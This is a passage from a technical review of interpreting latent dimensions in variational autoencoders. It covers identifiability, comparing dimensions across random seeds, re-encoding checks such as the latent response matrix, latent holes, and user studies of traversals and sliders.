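Allowing correlated noise removed most of the alignment, as the explanation predicts. But a score of 0.33 is far from 1, so the diagonal form only makes alignment more likely.

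In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) ran a similar control, replacing the diagonal Gaussian with a more flexible noise distribution. Disentanglement fell on both dSprites and 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered objects, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the measure. On dSprites, one measure fell from 0.19 to 0.10, averaged over ten seeds, while another fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 across seeds.

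### Where the alignment fails

The argument requires the factors to affect the output by different amounts. If size and brightness both had columns of squared length 4, the smallest error would be 8 at every angle, and the unrotated code would have no advantage. Rolínek and colleagues confirmed this with a linear β-VAE trained on points from a square, where the two factors are the coordinates along its sides. Four training runs produced codes at four arbitrary angles. The researchers then stretched one side of the square. In the table, the second column follows from the formula in step 2, and the other columns give their results.

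| Ratio of the two effects | Extra noise error after a 45-degree rotation | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 1.7% | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 0.20 ± 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.06 |

Even a small difference in cost was enough for nearly perfect alignment in this simple setting.

A harder problem is that the orthogonal directions may not be the ones people have in mind. For example, the images might show a bar of fixed height whose left and right edges vary. Moving one edge changes pixels only at that end, so the two edges have orthogonal effects. The bar's centre and width also have orthogonal effects, because widening the bar brightens both ends while shifting it brightens one end and darkens the other, so the products of the pixel changes cancel when summed. Which pair a VAE learns depends on the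 dataset. If most bars have similar widths but appear anywhere in the image, a typical change in the centre alters far more pixels than a typical change in width, so by this argument the VAE should learn centre and width. If the edges vary independently and by equal amounts, all rotations give the same loss.

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) slightly altered each image in dSprites and 3D Shapes, leaving all the factors intact but changing the directions in which neighbouring images differ most. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on VAEs performed as well as before. The success of VAEs on the original datasets therefore depended on a match between those directions and the factors.

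Whether a single dimension has its own meaning also depends on how training measures pixel errors. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) describes a dataset designed to prevent disentanglement under a particular reconstruction loss, and a modified loss that fixes the problem. Anyone interpreting a VAE's dimensions should therefore check whether the factors of interest change the output by clearly different amounts under the training loss.

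### What recent theory adds

Several recent results give conditions under which the data determine the factors, a property called identifiability. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) proves that independent factors are identifiable up to order and sign if the decoder meets two conditions, and that diagonal noise promotes both conditions on average.

Simon and colleagues go further and define factors as properties that change the output in orthogonal directions at every point. They also require a smooth, invertible decoder and rule out effects that appear only when several factors change together. Under these assumptions, the factors are identifiable, up to their order and the scale of each, in either of two cases:

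- The factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- The factors may be correlated, but every combination of their values can occur. Temperature and altitude qualify, because a heated room on a mountain is possible even though high places are usually cold.

They tested this on synthetic data with 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the exact probability of each data point. Flows trained normally fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Flows trained with a penalty on non-orthogonal Jacobians often recovered them almost perfectly, whether the factors were independent or correlated.

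This result is better seen as a way around the impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement than as a challenge to it, which is how Simon and colleagues present it. Locatello and colleagues had said that additional assumptions were necessary, and orthogonality is an assumption of that kind. The synthetic data satisfied it by construction. For photographs, nobody knows in advance whether the properties people care about change the pixels in orthogonal directions.

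Even when the factors are identifiable, a given training method may not find them. The square with equal sides has independent, uniform factors with orthogonal effects, so it appears to meet the conditions for identifiability, yet the linear β-VAE of Rolínek and colleagues recovered arbitrary rotations. They explain that a β-VAE picks out sources of variance rather than statistically independent factors.

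Other work drops the requirement that each factor have a single dimension. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves identifiability for subspaces, which are groups of dimensions whose axes within the group are arbitrary. There is evidence of such structure in models of natural images, which earlier studies of disentanglement largely neglected. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that VAEs from different model families share a colour subspace, aligned with brightness and with the opponent colour axes expected from the statistics of natural images. For such a model, it may be sound to say that a group of dimensions together represents colour, even if no single dimension has a simple name.

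### Comparing dimensions across seeds

Since theory can't guarantee that a dimension is meaningful, the practical test is to retrain the model and see whether the dimension comes back:

1. Train at least five models that differ only in seed.
2. Encode the same held-out inputs with each model and remove the inactive dimensions.
3. For each pair of models, correlate every remaining dimension of one with every remaining dimension of the other. Ignore the sign, since one model may store size from small to large and another from large to small.
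4. Match the dimensions one to one, starting with the strongest correlations.
5. Traverse the matched dimensions in each model and keep only the interpretations that recur.

The last step is necessary because the correlations compare only encoders, while a traversal is a claim about the decoder.

Suppose that two models, A and B, have three active dimensions each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
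|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | −0.97 | 0.02 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| A3 | −0.68 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

A1 recurs as B2 with the sign reversed. Neither A2 nor A3 matches a single dimension of B, but together they contain almost the same information as B1 and B3, with the axes rotated by about 45 degrees. If B's dimensions are uncorrelated, a linear prediction of A2 from all of them explains 0.70² + 0.04² + 0.69², or 97%, of its variance. Since only the plane recurs, one should interpret A2 and A3 together.

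A high correlation can also arise by chance. If two models learn the same plane with randomly rotated axes, the best match for a dimension has an average correlation of 0.90, and it exceeds 0.9 in 57% of cases. At a correlation of 0.9, moving one dimension by 2 still changes the other property by about 0.87. A suitable null comparison scales one model's active dimensions to equal variance and removes their correlations, then rotates them at random many times and repeats the matching after each rotation. A real match should be clearly stronger than the matches found after these random rotations.

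*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) scores a whole model by comparing it with models trained from other random seeds. A model scores high when each of its active dimensions has one strong counterpart in the other models and only weak links to their remaining dimensions. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) states the two assumptions behind the score, that disentangled codes resemble one another apart from the order and sign of their dimensions, and that entangled codes differ from run to run.

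Duan and colleagues evaluated the score on 5,400 models. Its rankings, made without labels, had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings by measures that use the true factors, fairly close to the 0.67 correlation of those measures with each other. The score needs few runs. In one test on dSprites, comparing each model with five others gave a correlation of 0.51 with a label-based measure, and 45 comparisons raised it only to 0.61. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies the approach beyond images, comparing all ten pairs of five seeds.

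The evidence supports using recurrence as a filter, but a dimension can recur for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning. The runs share an architecture, a loss and a dataset, so they can also share a bias. In the example with bars of similar width, every run might learn centre and width even if the programmer who drew the bars had chosen their edges independently. Duan and colleagues point out that hue and saturation describe colours as validly as red, green and blue do, so hue is not the only correct description even if a dimension for it recurs.

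Recurrence is also weak evidence that a model has learned every factor. Models that learn only some of the factors often get higher scores, according to Duan and colleagues, because current methods tend to leave out some factors to separate the rest more cleanly. A dimension that doesn't recur may still be meaningful in its own model. One well-disentangled model among many entangled ones scores badly because none of the others resemble it. Correlation can also miss a match between dimensions that store an angle or a category such as shape, because these have no natural order from low to high.

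Correlated factors in the training data are the most likely cause of a convincing but wrong interpretation of a dimension. If large squares are mostly on the left, every seed may produce a dimension that mixes size with position. The traversals will then agree across models, so training with more seeds won't reveal the mixture. Training on a dataset in which size and position vary independently would show whether the dimension still appears.

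## Checking a traversal by re-encoding its outputs

Each step of a traversal passes the decoder a hand-made code that the encoder might not produce for any input. For the impossible square with its left edge at pixel 40 and its right edge at pixel 30, the decoder might draw a thin bar around pixel 35, which looks like an ordinary result.

Re-encoding the image exposes the problem. The encoder might place the edges of the bar at 34 and 36. The right edge would then be six pixels from its chosen value, and the left edge would have moved from 40 to 34 although nobody changed it. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a systematic check in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*.

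### The latent response matrix

The check changes one dimension at a time and records which dimensions move:

1. Draw a code z from the prior. Decode it, encode the output and keep the encoder's mean, h(z).
2. Replace dimension j of z with a new random draw and leave the other dimensions alone. This gives z′.
3. Decode z′ and encode the output, which gives h(z′).
4. For every dimension k, record the difference between h(z′) and h(z).

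Repeating this for many codes and every j fills the latent response matrix M, whose entries are

$$M_{jk} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_k(z') - h_k(z))^2\big]}$$

Row j is the dimension that was changed, and column k is the dimension in which the change is measured. Two independent draws from a standard normal have an average squared difference of 2, so the factor ½ gives a diagonal score of 1 to a dimension whose set value is always recovered exactly by re-encoding.

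Suppose re-encoding returns 0.8 times the value of dimension j. The average squared difference is then 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. Half of that is 0.64, and the square root is 0.8. If dimension j is inactive, changing its value doesn't affect the decoder's output, so the two outputs are the same and the entry is 0.

Even an exact encoder can produce an entry of 0.8. In a linear VAE, it returns a mean closer to zero than the code behind the image, because the prior makes codes near zero more likely. The mean is the code multiplied by 1 − σ², so a dimension with σ² = 0.2 should have an entry of 0.8. This holds only roughly in a nonlinear VAE, but an entry far below 1 − σ² suggests that the encoder and decoder disagree.

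An off-diagonal entry above zero means that changing one dimension moved another. Suppose a model stores an angle as a point on a circle, with the cosine in dimension 1 and the sine in dimension 2. The code (0.6, 0.8) lies on the circle. Changing dimension 1 to 0 gives (0, 0.8), which lies inside the circle and matches no angle. If the decoder draws the nearest valid angle, re-encoding returns (0, 1), so dimension 2 moved from 0.8 to 1. Changing dimension 2 would move dimension 1 in the same way. When M₁₂ and M₂₁ are both positive and similar in size, Leeb and colleagues recommend treating the two dimensions as one variable.

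Zeros off the diagonal show that dimensions move independently of one another, but not that each has a meaning of its own. For example, the code (u, v) mixes size and brightness at 45 degrees. Every combination of u and v still describes a possible square, so an accurate encoder returns both values unchanged and the off-diagonal entries stay near zero.

### What the check found in 3D Shapes

Leeb and colleagues examined a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 latent dimensions, trained on rendered objects from the 3D Shapes dataset. The matrix's diagonal entries fell into two clear groups, one close to 0 and one close to 1, so they also served to screen out inactive dimensions.

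Dimensions 16 and 22 together held the floor colour. In the plane of these two dimensions, the dataset's codes formed ten tight groups. Decoding a grid of points across the plane, with all other dimensions fixed, showed a different floor hue for each group. A traversal of dimension 16 alone follows one straight line through this plane, so it shows only the hues whose regions it crosses. Someone who saw only that traversal might conclude that dimension 16 stores a few hues and that the rest are missing.

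The matrix also corrected a misreading of dimension 4, which a score based on predicting the factors from the code had linked to the object's scale. Changing dimension 20 strongly moved dimension 4, but changing dimension 4 did not move dimension 20. Leeb and colleagues conclude that dimension 20 controls scale and that dimension 4, which relates to shape, correlates with scale only through dimension 20. Of the four claims about capturing a factor, dimension 4 therefore meets the one about predicting scale but not the one about controlling it.

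When images are decoded with a new value in dimension 20, the encoder gives them a different value in dimension 4. They describe dimension 20 as a cause of dimension 4, but the decoder takes in all 24 dimensions at once, so neither dimension is computed from the other. The change in dimension 4 could occur because the decoder changes the object's shape along with its size, or because the encoder encodes the shape of larger and smaller objects inaccurately. Measuring the shape directly in the decoded images would distinguish between these explanations.

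### Scoring control over known factors

If the factors of variation have labels, the same procedure can show which factor each dimension controls. Leeb and colleagues take images that agree in every factor but one, such as floor hue, and draw the new values only from the codes of those images. A dimension that stores only scale hardly varies among them, so it should show almost no response. Repeating this for each factor c gives a conditioned response matrix M*, with one row per factor and one column per latent dimension. The causal disentanglement score (CDS) is

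$$\text{CDS} = \frac{\sum_j \max_c M^*_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j} M^*_{cj}}$$

The numerator includes only the largest response of each dimension, so any response to a second factor lowers the score. For example, if one dimension responds 0.9 to size and 0.1 to brightness, and another responds 0.1 to size and 0.9 to brightness, the ratio is 1.8/2 = 0.9. With two factors the ratio can't fall below 0.5, so Leeb and colleagues rescale the interval from 0.5 to 1 onto 0 to 1, and the score becomes 0.8.

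They compared the CDS with the disentanglement part of DCI, an established score. DCI trains a predictor from codes to factors and applies the same kind of formula to the importance of each dimension for each prediction. It uses only the encoder, while the CDS, as the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) points out, also takes the decoder into account. On 3D Shapes, the scores were:

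| β | CDS, 12 dimensions | DCI, 12 dimensions | CDS, 24 dimensions | DCI, 24 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Both scores rise with β and rank the four models of each size in the same order, so either could be used to choose among them here. The CDS is higher in every case, by 0.03 to 0.14. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI penalises models for correlations like the one between dimension 4 and scale. That is plausible, but the table doesn't show how much the scores vary across seeds, and the dimension 4 example comes from only one of the eight models.

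The scores diverged much more on MPI3D, a dataset of images of a robot arm. On its simplified rendered version, the model with β = 8 had a CDS of 1.0 and a DCI of 0.13. The CDS formula doesn't count how many factors the code holds, so even a model with a single active dimension that responds to a single factor would score 1.0. Collapse was common in these experiments, and two of the other MPI3D models had only two informative dimensions left. A CDS should therefore appear with the number of active dimensions and a list of the factors they cover.

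### Holes

The codes used to compute the response matrix are drawn from the prior, so some fall into holes, regions the encoder almost never fills. Leeb and colleagues treat a large gap between a code and its re-encoded version as a sign of a hole. Recomputing the matrix with the codes of held-out inputs, and taking the new values from the codes of other inputs, shows how much the holes affect the average. This doesn't avoid holes entirely, because a new value that is common in its own dimension can still form a rare combination with the values in the other dimensions.

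The weight on the divergence term largely determines how severe the holes are. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports that at a very high weight, the aggregate posterior nearly matched the prior and the holes became negligible, but the VAEs reconstructed images poorly. A model with sharp reconstructions therefore needs the re-encoding check more than one with blurry reconstructions.

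*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) compares sentences decoded from holes in the latent space of text models with sentences decoded from neighbouring ordinary codes, and finds that the two are unrelated in meaning. The holes were small and close together. A traversal with coarse steps can easily pass over one, or land in one by chance and show a single sentence that breaks the trend.

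Training can't prevent some failures. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) describes an autoencoder that stores points on a circle as a single number. If the number keeps rising as a point moves around the circle, it can't be back at its first value when the point returns to the start. The encoder has to cut the circle somewhere, and near the cut the decoded points no longer match the originals. A model that stores hue or rotation in one dimension has the same problem, and adding a second dimension solves it.

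Re-encoding can also help show where a single traversal should end. Suppose someone sets a dimension to 1, 2 and 3, and re-encoding returns 0.9, 1.7 and 1.8. The recovered value barely changes in the last step, so the decoder has probably reached the limit of the variation it learned. This is a reason to end the range near 2, in addition to the percentiles of the real codes. If the re-encoded values of the other dimensions stay about the same up to 2 and jump at 3, the last image probably belongs to a different part of the dataset.

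### Straight and curved paths

A path can leave the data even when both ends are codes of real inputs. Leeb and colleagues showed this with a double helix, two strands that wind around a common axis. They trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on 1,024 noisy points from the strands, then joined two codes with a straight line. The decoded path jumped between the strands twice. The line had crossed regions of code space that belong to the other strand or to neither.

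The encoded points form what researchers call a manifold, here a thin curved band in the plane of codes. To find a path that stays on it, Leeb and colleagues computed u(z) = h(z) − z on a grid of codes. This is an arrow from each code to the place where re-encoding takes it. Over most of the plane the arrows pointed towards the band, because the decoder had learned to ignore small disturbances of the code. The quantity

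$$H = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\cdot\frac{u(z)}{|u(z)|}$$

is high where arrows from different sides converge. A curved path through regions of high H stayed close to the data, without the jumps of the straight line.

The length of the arrows would not have been enough to find the band, because it falls to zero both where arrows converge and on the borders where they point away from each other. A code that re-encoding leaves unchanged can therefore still be one that no input produces. Re-encoding a few slightly shifted copies of it distinguishes the two cases, since copies near the data move back towards the code and copies near a border move away from it.

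Curved paths also helped with images. The straight path between two codes in the 3D Shapes model passed through blurry pictures with unrealistic shadows, which the curved path avoided. But the maps take a lot of computation. A grid of 100 by 100 codes requires 10,000 passes through the decoder and encoder, and adding a third dimension at the same spacing raises this to a million. Leeb and colleagues therefore map two dimensions at a time and use the response matrix to choose the pair. They acknowledge that the maps don't scale well to the large codes of high-quality image generators.

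Training a network to produce the path avoids the grid. In *Latent Traversals in Generative Models as Potential Flows*, Song, Keller and colleagues (2023) keep the generator fixed and train a small network for each path. The network's gradient gives the next step from any code. A classifier has to identify the path from a pair of successive images, which pushes the paths to have distinct effects. Another training term rewards steps that change the image strongly. In one of their examples, a straight direction from an earlier method rotated an object but also changed the background and the zoom, while their curved path only rotated it.

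These are selected examples, and the training for a fixed generator includes no term that measures whether the codes stay where the data are. A learned path therefore still needs a separate check, which is difficult for a GAN because it has no encoder.

Any curved path also makes the result harder to state. Several latent dimensions change along it in varying proportions, so the path can show a plausible transition from one image to another but not what a single dimension does.

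### When the encoder is wrong

All of these measurements depend on the encoder, which may handle decoded images badly. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that a normally trained VAE does not consistently re-encode its own outputs. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured handwritten digit, the image drifted. Training constrains the encoder only on the images in the dataset, so even a perfect minimum of the loss does not determine how it encodes other images. A large gap after re-encoding may therefore be due to a poor encoder, even when the decoded image is good.

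Cemgil and colleagues propose also training the encoder on the decoder's outputs. This can be done to an already trained VAE without the original data. It makes re-encoding a more reliable check, but it changes the codes, so any later analysis applies to the modified model.

Good reconstructions don't rule out a mismatch either. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, groups codes in two ways, by a rule fitted to the encoder's means and by the prototype that each decoded output most resembles. Agreement is the share of codes that both rules put in the same group. Hayashi constructs two VAEs that reconstruct every input perfectly and have identical training losses, yet agreement is 1 in one and 0 in the other.

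In five VAEs trained on handwritten digits, with ten groups, agreement averaged 0.770 for codes sampled from the encoder and 0.525 for codes drawn from the prior. The response matrix uses codes from the prior by default, so it relies on the codes where the encoder and decoder match less well. Hayashi proves that the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior limits how far agreement can shift, but the limit is loose, and a divergence of only 0.13 nats is enough to allow the observed drop.

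The figures also depend on the sorting rules. Across 240 VAEs, changing the rules for the same model changed agreement by a median of 0.565, so a single agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rules. The full table of encoder groups against decoder groups is more informative. An earlier paper, *Lost and Found in Translation* (Hayashi, 2026), shows that this table can distinguish groups that have swapped labels from groups that the decoder merges. In that paper's small two-dimensional example, agreement rose from 0.245 after 1,000 epochs of training to 0.980 after 200,000, so a model that passes the check when fully trained can fail it at an early checkpoint.

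The opposite error is also possible, since re-encoding can recover a code exactly even when the code has no visible effect on the image. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) modified existing image models so that re-encoding a decoded image returns the original code exactly. They used PCA to find directions in which images vary little. The modified decoder adds a faint correction along these directions, and the modified encoder uses it to recover the code.

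For such a model, the response matrix would have 1 everywhere on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, even for dimensions that the original decoder ignored and for codes in holes. Yet the decoded images differed very little from those of the unmodified decoder. A high diagonal entry is therefore evidence of control only when accompanied by a measured change in the output, such as a change in the square's side length.

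### Real images and large models

Leeb and colleagues tested mainly on synthetic datasets, but also included handwritten digits and real images of the robot arm. Later work has applied re-encoding to much larger models. Libman and colleagues encoded and decoded 179 images 25 times with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Between the 5th and the 25th round, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 12.48 decibels, which means the squared error grew roughly 18-fold. With their modified version, the ratio fell by 0.57 decibels. A small error after one round therefore does not rule out a substantial mismatch.

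Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, repeatedly decode and re-encode a code until it stops moving. They prove that if re-encoding brings nearby codes closer together, and the model fits the data well enough, each round moves a code towards regions where encoded data are dense. They then used a code's path to detect unfamiliar images in a large model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of the unfamiliar ones in four test sets. A method based on the nearest training codes wrongly accepted 35% to 100%, but it was a weak baseline because it did worse than chance on two of the sets.

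This supports using re-encoding to find atypical codes in models of real photographs. However, repeating it many times can produce a different code from the one being studied. In small autoencoders with 2 to 16 latent dimensions, Fumero and colleagues found that the final codes tended to decode to near copies of training images. A single round is therefore safer for checking a traversal.

The response matrix requires a lot of computation at this scale. With 1,000 starting codes, the 24-dimensional model needs about 25,000 round trips, while the 4,096-dimensional Stable Diffusion autoencoder studied by Fumero and colleagues would need about four million. The matrix would also test only the axes, and Leeb and colleagues warn that their tools miss structure that isn't aligned with the axes. For such a model, it makes more sense to choose a few directions in advance, move codes along each one,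 and measure how much of the movement after re-encoding is in the same direction and how much is in others.

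## What people learn from looking at traversals

Even when every code in a traversal is sound, someone has to look at the images and say what changes, usually the researchers who trained the model. In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), for example, one row decoded from camera images of a robot arm shows a cube either on the table or in the gripper, with nothing in between, and the paper gives two possible reasons for the jump. A figure like this can't show whether other people would understand the dimension the same way.

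Ross and colleagues tested people who had not built the models. These people did reliably better on a model designed to be understandable than on an entangled one when they used sliders, but not when they looked at static pictures.

### The models and the tasks

The study used dSprites and Sinelines, a dataset that Ross and colleagues made for the purpose. Each Sinelines example is a curve of 64 points that adds a sine wave to a straight line:

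$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

The five factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase.

Each dataset had three models, each with five latent dimensions. The ground-truth model takes the true factors as its code. For Sinelines it is the formula above, and for dSprites it is a decoder trained to draw images from the true factors. The other two were a VAE and a plain autoencoder. On the DCI disentanglement score, the ground-truth models reached 1.00, both VAEs 0.40, and the autoencoders 0.14 on dSprites and 0.21 on Sinelines. The ground-truth model should therefore score much higher than the autoencoder on a sound test of understanding.

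In the static task, workers saw one decoded example and guessed whether its value in a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. Elsewhere on the screen, some workers saw traversals of that dimension from five starting codes, with seven values each. Others saw exemplars, which are separate examples chosen for their value in the dimension: eight low, eight medium and eight high. Workers answered two questions per dimension and learned the right answer after each.

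In the slider task, which Ross and colleagues call interactive reconstruction, workers saw the outputs of two random codes. Each dimension had a slider, and workers moved the sliders to change the first output until it agreed with the second by at least 90%. The screen updated the image and the agreement as the sliders moved. Workers had five targets per model and could skip a target after actively trying for 30 seconds.

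Ninety crowd workers took part, 15 for each combination of dataset and task (sliders, exemplars or traversals). Each worker used all three models, in random order.

### Sliders separated the models and static pictures did not

The table gives the average share of targets reached with the sliders and the average share of correct answers in the static tasks, where guessing would score 0.33.

| Task and dataset | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
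|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders, dSprites | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Sliders, Sinelines | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Exemplars, dSprites | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Exemplars, Sinelines | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Traversals, dSprites | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across the study, so they lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.00011. With sliders, the difference between the ground truth and the autoencoder was significant at this threshold on both datasets. The VAE fell between the two but did not differ significantly from either. In the static tasks, no differences were significant with either exemplars or traversals.

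With 15 workers per group and such a strict threshold, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The ground-truth model's lead with exemplars on dSprites (0.75 against 0.61, p = 0.01) might hold up in a larger study. The small sample and strict threshold explain the Sinelines result less well, because there the autoencoder was ahead (0.81 against 0.65, p = 0.003). Workers who saw traversals of Sinelines also rated the autoencoder as easier than the ground-truth model (3.7 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale of difficulty).

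Workers were also about as confident with the autoencoder as with the ground-truth model. With exemplars on dSprites, their average agreement with "I'm confident I'm right" was 3.99 out of 5 for the autoencoder and 3.95 for the ground-truth model. For "The dial makes sense", it was 3.86 and 3.80. A person's impression that a dimension makes sense is therefore weak evidence that it does.

### Why the static tasks failed

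Before the main study, Ross and colleagues had three graduate students try the tasks while thinking aloud. The students could answer the static questions by matching pictures. One began by forming hypotheses about the dimensions, then dropped them as irrelevant to the answer. Another called the strategy "blind trust" in visual matching. Matching worked especially well for the Sinelines autoencoder. Its low examples sometimes all looked alike, as did its high ones, so a student could easily match an entangled dimension without understanding it.

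The ground-truth models had the opposite problem, because some simple factors are hard to judge from still pictures. Accuracy was close to 100% for shape, size and slope but fell to around the guessing rate for some others, especially rotation and phase. These two are periodic, and the task took its low values from the 1st to 5th percentile and its high values from the 95th to 99th. For an angle spread evenly over a full turn, low and high are therefore at most 36 degrees apart. Someone who could recognise only the middle value would still get two in three answers right. On dSprites, though, even the middle value often can't be told apart from the others, because a square or an oval looks the same after a 180-degree turn.

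Other factors were visible only in some examples. A slow sine wave looks like a slope, so its amplitude is hard to see. When the amplitude is small, changing the frequency hardly alters the curve.

The layout also caused errors. With traversals, workers had trouble with horizontal position, where the shape moves in the same direction as the row of images, but answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly. With exemplars, accuracy was intermediate for both. One student found exemplars easier in general because the images were already in three groups, whereas a traversal had to be divided up mentally. However, the study was not designed to decide between the two displays.

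The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of sliders. Ross and colleagues deliberately made the static task differ in several ways: it showed one dimension at a time, kept the pictures apart from the question, and gave feedback only after each answer. The question was also different. Testing whether sliders teach people more than traversals do would require two groups to study the same model, one with each display, and then take the same test.

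### Handwritten digits

The second study used handwritten digits, which have no known list of true factors. It compared five kinds of model on the slider task: an autoencoder, a VAE, InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. A β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between dimensions. The semi-supervised version also received the digit labels in training, so it had a separate control for choosing the digit. Each of the 105 workers used one model, with 15 workers for each row of the table. They had seven targets and needed 75% agreement.

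| Model | Latent dimensions | Targets reached | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 | not applicable |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 20.7 |

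The last column gives the mean squared error on digits left out of training.

The difference in completion between the five-dimensional autoencoder and the semi-supervised model was not significant at the corrected threshold (p = 0.0006). The models did differ significantly on another measure, the difference between the two images summed over the time workers spent trying. The real difference in completion may be larger, because the study excluded workers who reached no target. It kept 88% of those who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder.

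Much of the semi-supervised model's lead comes from its digit control, which required labels. The β-TCVAE was trained without labels, so its result is more informative about unsupervised training, but it is also weaker. Its lead over the autoencoder has p ≈ 0.01, calculated from the reported means and spreads. The comparison also used only one trained network for each kind of model. Locatello and colleagues attributed 41% of the variance in disentanglement scores to the random seed, so another training run might change the order of the unsupervised methods.

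Ten students did the same task while thinking aloud and could type a label next to each control. Half used models with five dimensions and half with ten. At five dimensions, about one student in five labelled any given dimension of the autoencoder. For the semi-supervised model, four students labelled the digit control, as "number", "digit" or "class", and all five described another dimension as some form of rotation or skew. Students agreed less on labels for the β-TCVAE. They labelled one dimension "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0", which suggests that it mixed stroke style with digit identity. The researchers decided which labels agreed, and the evidence would be stronger if someone who didn't know which model each label came from had done this.

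### Does reaching the target require understanding?

Someone can also reach a target by moving each slider until the agreement stops rising. Several students did this when they couldn't make sense of the dimensions, and one said it took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it.

Ross and colleagues therefore consider a rival explanation, that people always search roughly at random and succeed more often when a model can produce fewer different outputs. They use reconstruction error as a rough measure of how many outputs a model can produce, since a model that reconstructs more images accurately must be able to produce more of them. The digit autoencoder fits the rival explanation, because its error was low and people reached few targets with it. But the semi-supervised model was easier to use than the β-TCVAE despite having a lower error. The ground-truth model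 for Sinelines was also the easiest of its group, although it reproduces every curve exactly.

That is good evidence against size as the whole explanation, but separate controls may simply be easier to search. In the example of the squares, size and brightness are stored either separately or rotated by 45 degrees. To make a square larger by 2 at the same brightness, a person moves one slider in the first model, but has to raise u by 1.41 and lower v by 1.41 in the second. The first model takes fewer moves even for someone who never works out what the sliders mean.

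Two observations suggest that people understood the dimensions. Performance improved most consistently from the early to the late questions on the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, and students who said they understood a dimension often knew which way to move it before touching it. Asking people to predict a slider's effect before they move it would test this directly.

The measure of agreement is another weakness. It divides the number of pixels that are white in both images by the number that are white in either. If a vertical stroke two pixels wide shifts sideways by one pixel, the agreement drops from 1 to 1/3, although the two strokes look nearly the same. Eight of the ten students said the measure didn't match their sense of how similar two digits looked.

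The method also suits only codes with few dimensions. Ross and colleagues expect tens or hundreds of sliders to overwhelm people, and suggest grouping them or testing a few at a time. Even at ten dimensions, the students rated their understanding of the semi-supervised model 2.4 out of 5, down from 3.6 at five dimensions. The crowd workers' completion rate barely changed.

The study seems to have no published replication, though one could have gone unnoticed. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) includes a user study with biomedical researchers, but its tool shows metrics and plots of the codes and has no traversals.

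### How to display a traversal

Sliders are worth offering wherever the decoder is fast enough. Ross and colleagues ran theirs in the workers' own web browsers, and only two people out of hundreds reported problems. For a printed figure, their results suggest these precautions:

- If something moves horizontally, stack the steps vertically, or use an animation.
- If a factor is periodic, say so in the caption and show enough steps to follow the whole turn.
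- Choose some starting codes in which the effect can be seen, such as curves with a large amplitude when the dimension controls frequency.
- Show every active dimension, or a random selection, and not only the most meaningful rows.
- Mix in unlabelled rows from a model known to be entangled. If viewers find those equally convincing, the display can't support a claim about the other rows.

One can also test the labels by asking a colleague to match five of them to five unlabelled traversals from new starting codes. Someone guessing at random would match one correctly on average, and would match all five only once in 120 attempts. Success shows that the labels describe visible changes, but a label can be matched correctly and still omit a second change in the same traversal.

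### Labels from vision-language models

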